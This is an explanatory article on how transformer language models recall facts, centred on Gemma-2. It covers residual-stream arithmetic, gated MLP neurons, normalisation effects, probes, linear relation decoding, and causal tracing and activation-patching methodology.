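# Knowledge localisation in transformer MLP layers and the residual stream, with Gemma-2 as the main case

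## How a transformer turns a question about a fact into an answer

Knowledge localisation is the attempt to find which parts of a neural network the recall of a particular fact depends on. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. Most of the work concerns language models, which take a stretch of text and assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Given "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a competent model puts most of the probability on "Paris". The prompt does not contain that answer, so the association has to come from the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and then stay the same for every prompt.

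Researchers usually write a factual association as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is in the city of, Paris). The prompt supplies the subject and relation, and the model has to produce the object. Much of the recent work uses Gemma-2, a family of open models that Google released in 2024, partly because of the tools available for it. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides sparse autoencoders for every layer of the 2B and 9B versions. These are networks that break an activation into a few directions from a large dictionary.

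### From tokens to the residual stream

A tokeniser first splits the prompt into tokens. Gemma-2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens. A common word such as "city" is usually one token, while a rare name may be several. The model then looks up an embedding for each token, which is a learned vector of 2,304 numbers in the 2B model. The most important positions in what follows are "Tower", the last token of the subject, and "of", the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

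The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer). Neither replaces the vector at a position. Each computes a new vector and adds it to the one already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running total the residual stream. For position $i$ after $L$ layers it is

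$$x_i^{L} = x_i^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}\right)$$

where $x_i^0$ is the embedding, $a_i^l$ is what attention adds in layer $l$, and $m_i^l$ is what the MLP layer adds. Because everything arrives by addition, whatever one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them adds its negative.

Attention and MLP layers differ in which positions they draw on. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, eight per layer in Gemma-2 2B. Leaving normalisation aside, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position $i$ as

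$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

The weights $A_{ij}$ are positive, sum to one and depend on the prompt. The matrix $W_{OV}$ is fixed and determines which part of $x_j$ the head copies and in what form. Since $j$ runs over all positions up to $i$, information at "Tower" can reach "of". An MLP layer's output at position $i$ depends only on $x_i$, so at "of" it can respond to the Eiffel Tower only if attention has already brought the name there.

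Because of the condition $j \le i$, the vector at "Tower" depends only on "The Eiffel Tower", so it is the same whether the prompt goes on to ask for the city, the architect or the height. If the location enters the stream at that position, this happens regardless of which question follows, and other things the model has learned about the tower presumably enter with it. In a prompt that puts the relation first, such as "The city that contains the Eiffel Tower is", the vector at "Tower" can also depend on the relation.

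Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, summarise the account that most studies start from. Early attention layers gather the tokens of a name at its last token. Early MLP layers then add attributes of the subject at that position, which is called subject enrichment. Finally, attention at the end of the prompt retrieves the attribute that matches the relation in the prompt, which is called attribute extraction. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised version for the prompt "Michael Jordan plays". An MLP layer at "Jordan" combines the two names and adds information about the player from its weights, and an attention head then carries this information to the last position. Experiments must determine how closely real models follow this scheme.

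### An MLP layer as a sum over neurons

An MLP layer performs three operations on the vector at one position, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) lists: it projects the vector to a higher dimension, applies a non-linear function, and projects the result back to the original width. Each entry of the longer vector in the middle is a neuron. Ferrando and colleagues rewrite the whole computation as a sum over these neurons:

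$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_{u} n_u(x)\, w_u$$

Here $n_u(x)$ is the activation of neuron $u$, a single number that depends on the input, and $w_u$ is the vector that the neuron writes, which is fixed after training. The neuron therefore always writes along the same line, and only the amount varies. This is why some researchers describe MLP layers as key-value memories, where the key is a pattern to match and the value is the stored content.

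In GPT-2 and other older models, one reading vector per neuron determines the activation. Gemma-2 has a gated MLP, of the type called GeGLU, with two reading vectors per neuron, a gate $g_u$ and a linear input $p_u$:

$$n_u(x) = \text{GELU}(g_u \cdot x)\,(p_u \cdot x)$$

GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. The second factor can be positive or negative. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) points out that the same neuron can therefore add the vector it writes in one context and subtract it in another.

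In a toy example with two neurons, the residual stream has four coordinates, which stand for "Eiffel Tower", "Colosseum", "Paris" and "iron". The input at "Tower" is $x = (2, 0, 0, 0)$.

- Neuron 1 has gate $(1.5, 0, 0, 0)$, linear input $(0.5, 0, 0, 0)$ and written vector $(0, 0, 1, 0)$. The gate product is 3, which GELU leaves at about 3, and the other product is 1, so the activation is 3.
- Neuron 2 has gate $(2, 0, 0, 0)$, the same linear input, and written vector $(0, 0, 0, 1)$. Its activation is 4.

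The layer's output is

$$3\,(0,0,1,0) + 4\,(0,0,0,1) = (0, 0, 3, 4)$$

so the location and the material both enter the stream, although the prompt will ask only for the location. With the Colosseum as the subject, $x = (0, 2, 0, 0)$, and both activations are zero. The weights that link the tower to Paris are identical in the two runs.

Actual neurons rarely correspond to a single attribute. A feature is one direction in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, and it is active on only a small share of inputs. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of these directions, lists one from layer 9 of Gemma-2 2B that a language model has labelled "the city of Paris". *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) defines a polysemantic neuron as one that activates for several unrelated features. A network that represents more features than it has neurons must have some polysemantic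 neurons.

### Gemma-2's dimensions and its second normalisation

The "Feedforward dim" figures in *Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report by Google DeepMind's Gemma Team, are twice the number of neurons per layer, because they count the gate and the linear input separately. The report lists 18,432 for the 2B model, 28,672 for the 9B model and 73,728 for the 27B model. The configuration in Hugging Face's *Gemma2* documentation gives 9,216 for the 2B dimensions, and a printout of the 27B model in *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2024), published for Google, shows 36,864 neurons per layer.

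The report's own parameter totals confirm the smaller numbers. For the 2B model, three matrices of 2,304 by 9,216 in each of 26 layers, plus the attention and normalisation weights, add up to 2,024,517,888 parameters, exactly the reported non-embedding count. The same calculation for the 9B model, with 14,336 neurons per layer, gives its reported count of 8,324,201,984.

| | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B |
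|---|---|---|
| Layers | 26 | 42 |
| Residual stream width | 2,304 | 3,584 |
| Neurons per MLP layer | 9,216 | 14,336 |
| Neurons in the whole model | 239,616 | 602,112 |
| MLP share of non-embedding weights | 82% | 78% |

Gemma-2 alternates between local attention layers, which cover the most recent 4,096 tokens, and global layers, which cover 8,192. A factual prompt like the Eiffel Tower one is only about ten tokens long and fits within either span, so heads in both types of layer can attend to the same positions.

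Normalisation matters more. Many transformers normalise only the input to each attention or MLP layer. Gemma-2 normalises the output as well, an arrangement that Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, analysed and named. For an MLP layer the update is

$$x \leftarrow x + \text{Norm}_2\big(\text{MLP}(\text{Norm}_1(x))\big)$$

and attention layers follow the same pattern. Gemma 3 does too, according to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025). The purpose is stable training. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, the variance of the stream could grow exponentially with depth when only the input was normalised, and the second normalisation brought the growth down to roughly linear.

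Both steps use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Writing $m$ for the raw MLP output and $\gamma$ for the gains, the contribution of neuron $u$ to the residual stream becomes

$$\frac{n_u\,(\gamma \odot w_u)}{\text{rms}(m)}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The denominator depends on every neuron in the layer. In the toy case, with all gains at 1, the raw output $(0,0,3,4)$ has a root mean square of 2.5, so the stream receives $(0, 0, 1.2, 1.6)$. Now switch off neuron 2. The raw output is $(0,0,3,0)$, its root mean square is 1.5, and the stream receives $(0,0,2,0)$. Neuron 1 has the same activation and the same written vector as before, yet its contribution to "Paris" has gone from 1.2 to 2. Doubling both activations, on the other hand, would change nothing at all. Before the gains,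 every MLP output in Gemma-2 2B has a length of about 48, the square root of 2,304, however strongly the neurons fire.

In a single recorded run, the denominator is a fixed number, so the sum over neurons remains exact. But silencing one neuron changes the denominator, which rescales the contributions of the other 9,215. The effect is probably slight for a typical neuron, which accounts for little of the layer's total, and larger for a dominant neuron or a big group. Lieberum and colleagues trained their MLP autoencoders on the MLP output after rescaling, which is the vector added to the residual stream.

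### From the last position to a probability

After the final layer, the model predicts the next token from the vector at "of" alone. Gemma-2 normalises this vector once more and takes its dot product with each vocabulary token's vector in the embedding table, which it reuses from the input step. The results are the logits, one score per token. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so a difference of 4 between two logits means odds of about 55 to 1.

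Before the softmax, Gemma-2 replaces each logit $z$ with $30\tanh(z/30)$, which keeps all scores between −30 and 30. If "Paris" had a raw logit of 18 and "Rome" one of 14, the capped values would be about 16.1 and 13.1, and the odds in favour of "Paris" would fall from about 55 to 1 to about 21 to 1. The cap never changes the order of the candidates. But the same change in a raw logit can change the probability of "Paris" by different amounts depending on the starting logits, which matters when comparing interventions by the change in probability they cause.

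### Three meanings of "where"

"Where is the fact?" can be a question about storage (which weights hold the association between the tower and Paris), availability (at which layer and position "Paris" becomes present in the activations), or output (which components raise the logit of "Paris" at the last position). In the toy case, the fact is stored in the reading and written vectors of neuron 1 and becomes available at "Tower", just after the MLP layer. The example has no output stage. In a full model, attention heads would have to carry "Paris" onward.

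The model stores facts only in its weights. The residual stream carries facts while the model processes a prompt, but the model computes it from scratch for each prompt, starting from the embeddings. Software for running Gemma-2 can keep some intermediate results while it generates a text, but only to avoid computing them again. The stream can even carry facts that the weights lack, as when a prompt gives the birthplace of an invented person and then asks for it.

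Looped transformers run the same block of layers several times. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) trained small looped models to memorise synthetic biographies and measured how much of each fact a decoder could read after each loop. In models with eight loops, the readable information reached 95% of its final level about 48% of the way through the loops when the biographies covered 20,000 people, and about 84% of the way through when they covered 100,000, though the final levels were almost equal. Every loop uses the same weights, so the delay cannot be due to facts being stored in a deeper layer. When the training objective scored the answer after each loop, with a separate readout for each, nearly all the information was readable after the first loop in all eight configurations. Gemma-2 has no loops, so these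 numbers will not apply to it, but the experiment shows that the layer at which a fact becomes readable is weak evidence about which weights store it.

The layer at which information counts as available also depends on the method used to read it. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", *MicroLens* (2026) traces the intermediate answer through the 34 layers of Gemma-3-4B with a readout called the J-lens. "Texas" is readable at the "Dallas" token from layer 6 and reaches the last token at layer 23, three layers before "Austin" appears. Across a set of US cities, the state is readable at the city token from about layer 7 with the J-lens, but only from layer 22 with an older readout, the logit lens. Hochman and colleagues make a related complaint that "retrieval" could mean either a gradual accumulation over many layers or the single point at which the vector becomes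 sufficient for the right answer.

Output is the easiest of the three to measure and the easiest to mistake for storage. Ferrando and colleagues show that, ignoring the final normalisation and the logit cap, the logit of "Paris" is a sum with one term for the embedding at the last position, "of", and one for each attention head and MLP layer acting there. An MLP layer that supplied the location at "Tower" has no separate term for that contribution. The contribution reaches the sum through the heads that copied the location to "of", so a ranking by direct effect on the logit would put those heads at the top.

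## What weights and activations show when read without changing them

The idea that MLP layers store facts came from studies published between 2020 and 2023, on older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-J. Researchers inspected a trained model's weights, or recorded its activations on ordinary text, and looked for recognisable content. They mostly left the model unchanged, so their evidence is correlational.

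### Neurons as keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, treated each neuron's reading vector as a key and the vector it writes as a value. They studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, trained on WikiText-103, a collection of over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. The model's MLP layers use the older, ungated design and set negative activations to zero.

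"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" investigated what a key responds to by computing its activation on every prefix of every training sentence. For example, the prefixes of "I love dogs" are "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". A graduate student in language processing then examined the 25 prefixes with the highest activations for each of 160 keys, ten per layer. The student noted any pattern that occurred in at least three of a key's 25 prefixes and labelled it shallow (recurring wording) or semantic (a recurring topic). Every key had at least one pattern, with an average of 3.6, and between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted some pattern.

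Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9. One key in layer 1, for instance, responded to text ending in the word "substitutes". Semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16, where one key responded to passages about television shows that shared no wording. A second test on 1,600 keys supported this division. Deleting the last token of a prefix changed a key's activation more than deleting the first, but the effect was weaker in the upper layers.

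Geva and colleagues multiplied each value vector, which a neuron writes to the residual stream, by the output embedding table to score every token in the vocabulary. They then checked whether the top token was the word following the training prefix that most strongly activated the matching key. Agreement was close to zero in layers 1 to 10 and rose to 3.5% in higher layers. Chance agreement would be 0.0004%, so some upper neurons do link a pattern to its likely continuation, but for the great majority the top token was a different word.

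This does not show that a neuron stores a fact. The patterns were phrases and topics, and nobody tested whether a key matched an entity while its value held one of the entity's attributes. The top 25 prefixes are also the ones that activate a neuron most strongly, and its ordinary activations may follow other patterns. Single neurons usually did not determine a layer's output either. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active on a typical input, and in at least 68% of cases the top token of the layer's whole output differed from the top token of every one of its neurons. A fact could well be spread over many neurons. The key-value account is still in use, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares such neurons with the features that researchers now use more often.

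### Projecting written vectors onto the vocabulary

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, developed the second half of this method. If $E$ is the embedding table, with one row $e_t$ per token, the projection of neuron $u$ is

$$r_u = E\,w_u$$

which is a list of scores, one per token. The scores have a direct meaning if the model predicts from the residual stream immediately after the neuron writes to it. Leaving normalisation aside, the probability of token $t$ is then

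$$p(t \mid x + n_u w_u) \propto \exp(e_t \cdot x)\,\exp(n_u\, e_t \cdot w_u)$$

If a neuron scores 0.5 for "Paris" and 0.1 for "Rome", and its activation is 3, it multiplies the odds of "Paris" against "Rome" by $\exp(3 \times (0.5 - 0.1))$, or about 3.3.

One vector in GPT-2 has "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi" among its highest-scoring tokens. To see how common such vectors are, annotators looked for patterns in the top 30 tokens of 120 GPT-2 vectors. They could assign 37% of the tokens to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors of similar size, so part of the apparent meaning comes from people's readiness to see patterns. Geva and colleagues also intervened in one experiment, fixing the activations of ten neurons with harmless top tokens, such as "safe" and "thank", at a high value. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, toxic completions fell from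 58.5% to 30.8%, though GPT-2 became somewhat worse at predicting text in general. The top tokens were therefore a usable guide to what those neurons do.

These projections are a less direct guide to factual recall. What a neuron writes at "Tower" reaches the end of the prompt only through attention heads. The neuron could therefore supply the location in a form that those heads convert to "Paris", even if "Paris" is not near the top of the neuron's projection.

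In Gemma-2, a gated neuron with a negative activation promotes the tokens at the bottom of its list. Because of the second normalisation, the vector to project is $\gamma \odot w_u$ rather than $w_u$.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while the model's own weights stay fixed. To find where the city of a landmark becomes readable, one would record the residual stream at the last subject token for many landmarks and fit, separately for each layer $l$,

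$$p(\text{city} \mid x^l) = \text{softmax}(W^l x^l + b^l)$$

Probes are tested on landmarks left out of their training set. If accuracy is 30% after layer 9 and 70% after layer 10, then layer 10 added something that made the city easier to read. Its MLP layer is a plausible source, but attention writes to the same position. Probing between the attention layer and the MLP layer would show which one was responsible, but not whether it retrieved the city from its weights or converted information already present into a form the probe can use. Researchers have nevertheless used probes to choose which layers of Gemma-2 9B to edit.

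Probe accuracy tends to rise gradually from layer to layer. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, trained linear probes at every layer of five models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families. The probes predict the output vector of the answer's first token and are scored by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right token always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. For facts about people, the score averaged 0.44 at the input embeddings and 0.69 at the best layer. The best layer was usually 50% to 80% of the way through the network.

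Before the first layer, the vector at the last subject token contains only that token's embedding, so the probe's starting value of 0.44 must come from the token itself and from how common each answer is. A surname, for example, is a clue to where someone was born. Only the rise above 0.44 can reflect what the layers add. On a separate set of facts that the models demonstrably knew, the best probes ranked the right token first in 53% to 55% of cases, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. Ravfogel and colleagues describe their evidence from these pretrained models as correlational.

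*Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a linear probe on a sentence's vector can predict the model's answer to a question about that sentence. It measures the mismatch between the probe's probabilities and the model's with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. For questions about tense, the divergence was about 0.23 in Gemma-2 2B and 0.02 in Llama-3.1 8B. The other properties tested were truthfulness, language and subjectivity, so the difference between the models may not carry over to facts about entities.

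### Decoding a relation with one linear map

A classifier can learn a task by itself and so exaggerate what the model represents. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, avoided this by deriving the readout from the model. Let $s$ be the vector at the last subject token in an intermediate layer, and $F(s)$ the final-layer vector from which the model predicts the object, given a prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the". They approximated the computation between the two as

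$$F(s) \approx \beta W s + b$$

$W$ is the average of the Jacobians $J_i$ (the matrices of derivatives of the output with respect to $s$) computed at eight example subjects $s_i$. The offset $b$ is the average of $F(s_i) - J_i s_i$. The averaged map underestimates the size of changes in the output, and the constant $\beta$ corrects for this.

The same $W$ and $b$ are used for every subject of a relation, and they come from eight other examples, so they are unlikely to contain the link between Miles Davis and the trumpet. If the map yields "trumpet", that information was probably already in $s$. The method worked much worse on the subject's initial embedding, which suggests that the layers between that embedding and $s$ had added the information.

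Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, mainly on GPT-J, and scored only facts the model got right. For 48% of the relations, the linear map gave the model's answer for more than half of the subjects. For company CEOs, no linear method matched GPT-J's answer more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, repeated the measurement on the newer OLMo-3-7B and found a similar spread. They tuned the layer and $\beta$ on the same subjects they scored, so the figures are somewhat inflated.

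| Relation | Map matches the model's answer | Subjects per distinct object |
|---|---|---|
| Person's sport | 95% | 63.6 |
| Country's capital | 88% | 1.0 |
| Landmark's country | 80% | 9.2 |
| Person's university | 59% | 1.3 |
| Company's headquarters | 54% | 4.1 |
| Country's currency | 40% | 1.3 |
| Person's father | 7% | 1.0 |
| Company's CEO | 5% | 1.0 |

Some of the successes are weaker than they look, because both studies compare only the first token of the answer. In the university relation, the model's answer began with "University" for 54 of 91 people, and a map can match that token without any information about the person. Two relations about the years of presidents' births and elections at first scored 100% because the tokeniser had put a bare space before each year, and only that space was being compared. After a correction, the scores were 74% and 79%.

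Differences between relations in how well a linear map works seem to depend largely on the subjects. Rohweder and colleagues built a readout from the neutral prompt "{} is known for", filled in with the subject's name, and used no information about any relation. They recorded how highly this readout ranked the model's answer to each relation's question. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated with the linear map's success at 0.74 in OLMo-3-7B and 0.69 in Gemma-2 9B. A linear map appears to work best where the answer is already prominent in the subject's vector.

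The matrix $W$ may also be less specific to its relation than the method implies. The researchers took 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and combined the $W$ for "largest city" with the $b$ for "capital". The hybrid produced the capital for 12 of them, as many as the original map, while $b$ alone produced none. This agrees with *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025), which applied each relation's map to the subjects of other relations and concluded that the maps extract broad, recurring properties.

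### When an attribute is readable but unused, or used but unreadable

Hernandez and colleagues created a case in which the model's output differs from what a readout finds. Their prompts stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the sentence a third time. GPT-J gave the true answer for 2% of 11,891 such prompts. The linear map, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first for 54% and in the top three for 71%. "London" could often be read at "England" when the model was about to output "Oslo". Similarly, a probe that finds "Paris" at "Tower" does not show whether the model's answer depends on it. For many relations, Hernandez and colleagues did find causal support. They inverted the map to compute a change to the subject's vector that would produce a different object, and checked that the model's answer changed accordingly.

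Failure to read an attribute also doesn't prove that it is absent. OLMo-3-7B correctly answered both questions about all 22 countries, but the original map recovered only 12 of the capitals. The map gave Paris for Morocco and Ivory Coast, and did worst on countries that appear less often in text. The vector could encode the missing capitals non-linearly, or the model could retrieve them at a later layer or another position.

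The result also depends on which layer is read. In GPT-J, a linear map could decode a person's sport from the vector at their name between about layers 7 and 17, but it was far less successful in later layers. This drop did not occur when the researchers removed the words between the name and the sport. Their explanation is that in late layers the vector at a position stops describing its own token and starts predicting the next one, so an attribute can disappear from the subject's position after the model has used it there.

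Vocabulary projection is least reliable in the early layers. It assumes that a direction has the same meaning in every layer, so the near-zero agreement that Geva and colleagues found in layers 1 to 10 may mean only that lower layers use different directions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduces the J-lens to correct for this. Before projecting an activation, the J-lens multiplies it by a Jacobian averaged over a thousand prompts to estimate how the later layers would transform it. Even then, the readings in roughly the first third of the layers are noisy and mostly uninterpretable. In Gemma-2 2B, that third would be about the first nine layers, including those where subject enrichment should begin. A lack of recognisable words there is therefore only weak evidence that the MLP layers don't contribute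 to a fact.

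## Restoring activations in a damaged run

To learn which activations an answer depends on, researchers have to change something inside the model and measure the effect on the output. In activation patching, they replace an internal activation in one run with its value from another. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known version, causal tracing, which damages the subject of a prompt and then restores the model's internal state one piece at a time.

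### Three runs and two differences

Causal tracing compares three runs of the same prompt. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" normally, and the researchers save its activations. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The prompt still calls for a city, but most of the information about which landmark it concerns is gone. The restored run uses the same noisy embeddings, but the researchers overwrite the vector at one token and layer with its value from the clean run. All later layers then run as usual.

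Let $P$ be the probability of the right answer in the clean run, $P_*$ its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,h}$ its probability after restoring the state $h$. The total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of the state are

$$\text{TE} = P - P_* \qquad\qquad \text{IE}(h) = P_{*,h} - P_*$$

Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run and 0.05 in the corrupted run, and restoring the vector at "Tower" after layer 8 brings it back to 0.35. The total effect is 0.55 and the indirect effect is 0.30, so restoring this one vector recovers about 55% of the probability lost to the noise. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer produces a map of indirect effects. For a ten-token prompt in Gemma-2 2B, that takes 260 restored runs per sample of noise.

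The entries in such a map do not add up to the total effect. The vectors at "Tower" after layers 8 and 9 contain much the same information, so restoring either one alone might recover 0.30. A high indirect effect shows only that restoring a clean state is enough to recover part of the total effect. The undamaged model might still produce the answer without that state, through a different path in the network.

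### The early site and the late site

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The statements came from CounterFact, their dataset of facts paired with false alternatives. On average, the noise reduced the probability of the correct token from 27.0% to 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

Two regions of the map had large indirect effects. The late site, at the last token of the prompt in the upper layers, is unsurprising because the model predicts from that position, and restoring its final vector recovers the answer completely. Meng and colleagues describe the early site, at the last subject token in the middle layers, as a new discovery.

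To separate the effects of the MLP and attention layers, they restored only what one type of layer had added to the residual stream. Restoring a single layer's output usually had a negligible effect, so they restored the outputs of ten consecutive layers at once.

| Restored activation in GPT-2 XL | Position | Average indirect effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| One residual stream vector, layer 15 | Last subject token | 8.7 |
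| Ten MLP outputs, centred on layer 17 | Last subject token | 6.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | 1.6 |
| Ten attention outputs, centred on layer 32 | Last token of the prompt | 8.0 |

The first figure is less certain than the others because an appendix to the same paper reports that the probability rises to 15.0% after restoration, which would be an effect of only 6.5 points.

Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP layers recall a subject's properties at the subject's last token, and that attention later copies those properties to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could hold any given fact. They tested the proposal with ROME, which edits the weights of one MLP layer.

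The averages conceal a good deal of variation. For a question about the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player". For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the word "Electric" made little difference. In another case, GPT-2 XL seemed to guess that a musician played the piano largely from the word "performing" in the prompt. The sample contains only statements that the model completed correctly, and some of those may be good guesses. (*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) puts the number of known facts behind the conclusion at 1,209.)

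*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) repeated the tracing and found no clean division between early MLP layers and late attention layers for many individual facts. For some, the MLP layers also had an effect at the late site. The division was weaker still for grammar. For subject-verb agreement, the MLP effects were strongest in layers 30 to 35, above the attention peak near layer 25. The grammar result slightly favours Meng and colleagues, since it suggests that causal tracing does not produce the same pattern for every task.

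### What an early state restores

The map of indirect effects does not show where facts are stored. In the extreme case, the researchers restore the embeddings of all the subject's tokens before the first layer, which makes the corrupted run identical to the clean run. The indirect effect then equals the total effect, the largest value possible, although no MLP layer has run yet. The restored embeddings identify the Eiffel Tower, and the later layers, whose weights the noise did not change, supply the city.

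Restoring a whole residual stream vector in an early layer can also bring back "Paris" merely because it restores the subject's identity. The link to Paris may be in the weights of later layers, and the vector may not yet contain the city in any form.

Meng and colleagues partly separated the two possibilities with a further test. They restored the vector at the last subject token but held every MLP output at that token at its value from the corrupted run, so that later MLP layers could not respond to the restored vector. They call this severing the MLP layers. The restored vector then lost its effect in the lowest layers but kept most of it in higher layers. Severing the attention layers in the same way produced no such transition.

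In an invented example, restoring layer 3 raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.05 to 0.25, but only to 0.06 when the MLP layers are severed. Restoring layer 20 raises it to 0.25 with the MLP layers intact and to 0.23 with them severed. The effect of restoring layer 3 therefore depends almost entirely on later MLP layers, whose contribution is mostly complete by layer 20. This comparison is much better evidence of the MLP layers' role than the size of the layer 3 effect alone.

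However, the MLP layers could be turning the tokens of the name into a single, recognisable entity rather than retrieving the city. Later layers or attention heads would then derive the location from that entity. An MLP layer that did only this would look just as important when severed. It would also look important when researchers restore MLP outputs, because a clean output that identifies the tower can help as much as one that contains "Paris".

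The position of the peak is ambiguous for a related reason. When researchers restore only the vector at "Tower", the vector at "Eiffel" remains noisy. In the first layer or two, the vector at "Tower" may contain little more than the word itself, so its indirect effect can grow in later layers simply because attention has added the rest of the name. The effect shrinks in the upper layers once attention heads have copied the damaged version to the end of the prompt. A peak at layer 15 therefore marks where the vector is complete enough to help and later layers can still copy its information. It is better evidence of when information leaves the subject's position than of when it arrives.

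### How the method changes the map

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how far these results depend on technical choices, including how the prompt is damaged. Researchers can replace the subject with a similar one that has the same number of tokens, such as replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, instead of adding noise. The model then processes ordinary text in both runs.

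Zhang and Nanda built 145 such pairs and restored MLP outputs at the last subject token of GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time. The effect of restoring them peaked clearly around layer 16 when the run was damaged with noise, but the peak was hardly visible when the subject was swapped. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a swapped subject.

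Noise may push the model into states that never occur in normal use, and another task shows signs of this. When GPT-2 small is given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", certain attention heads copy the name "Mary" to the output. On clean prompts, these heads placed an average weight of 0.58 on the correct name. Swapping the names preserved this behaviour with the roles reversed, but adding noise split the attention almost evenly between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the heads that steer this attention recovered the whole effect after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

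The gap may have a second cause. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both landmarks in European capitals, so swapping one for the other keeps that shared information and measures only the effect of what distinguishes them, whereas noise removes the shared information too. Zhang and Nanda do not dismiss the results from noise, and in some arithmetic tasks the swap gave the sharper peak. Meng and colleagues had found that their map changed little under other noise distributions, provided the noise was strong enough, but that comparison did not include a swapped subject.

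The measured recovery also depends on the metric. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, for example the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and express each restoration as a share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. If these two cities were the only candidates in the earlier example, the clean, corrupted and restored probabilities of 0.60, 0.05 and 0.35 would give logit differences of 0.41, −2.94 and −0.62. The restored vector would then recover 69% of the loss, compared with 55% by probability. In Gemma-2, the share would also depend on whether one reads the logits before or after the cap.

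In GPT-2 XL, the choice of measure affected which tokens seemed important. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects across layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens.

| How the subject was damaged | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When noise caused the damage and the logit difference measured the effect, the middle tokens mattered more than the last one. Probability also has the weakness that it cannot fall below zero, so when the damage leaves the right answer with almost no probability, the measure cannot detect components that work against that answer.

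Restoring several layers at once also makes the peak stand out more. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) restores five layers by default, and Meng and colleagues restored ten. Zhang and Nanda found a weak peak when they restored single layers. When they damaged the run with noise and measured the effect by probability, the peak from joint restoration was higher than the peak from summing the single-layer effects, by a factor of 1.40 for three layers, 1.75 for five and 1.59 for ten.

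The probability scale alone can produce an excess of this size. Suppose "Paris" starts with a probability of 0.05, and restoring either of two layers adds 2 to the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome". Restoring one layer raises the probability to 0.28, a gain of 0.23. Restoring both raises it to 0.74, a gain of 0.69, which is 1.5 times the sum of the separate gains even though the layers do not interact. The probability scale cannot be the whole explanation, because the excess was typically at least 20% across the combinations of measures and kinds of damage that Zhang and Nanda tried. They suggest that restoring adjacent layers stops damaged information from re-entering between them, or that the layers jointly perform a step that none can perform alone. In either case, the result for layer 17 of GPT-2 XL is about layers 13 to 22 together.

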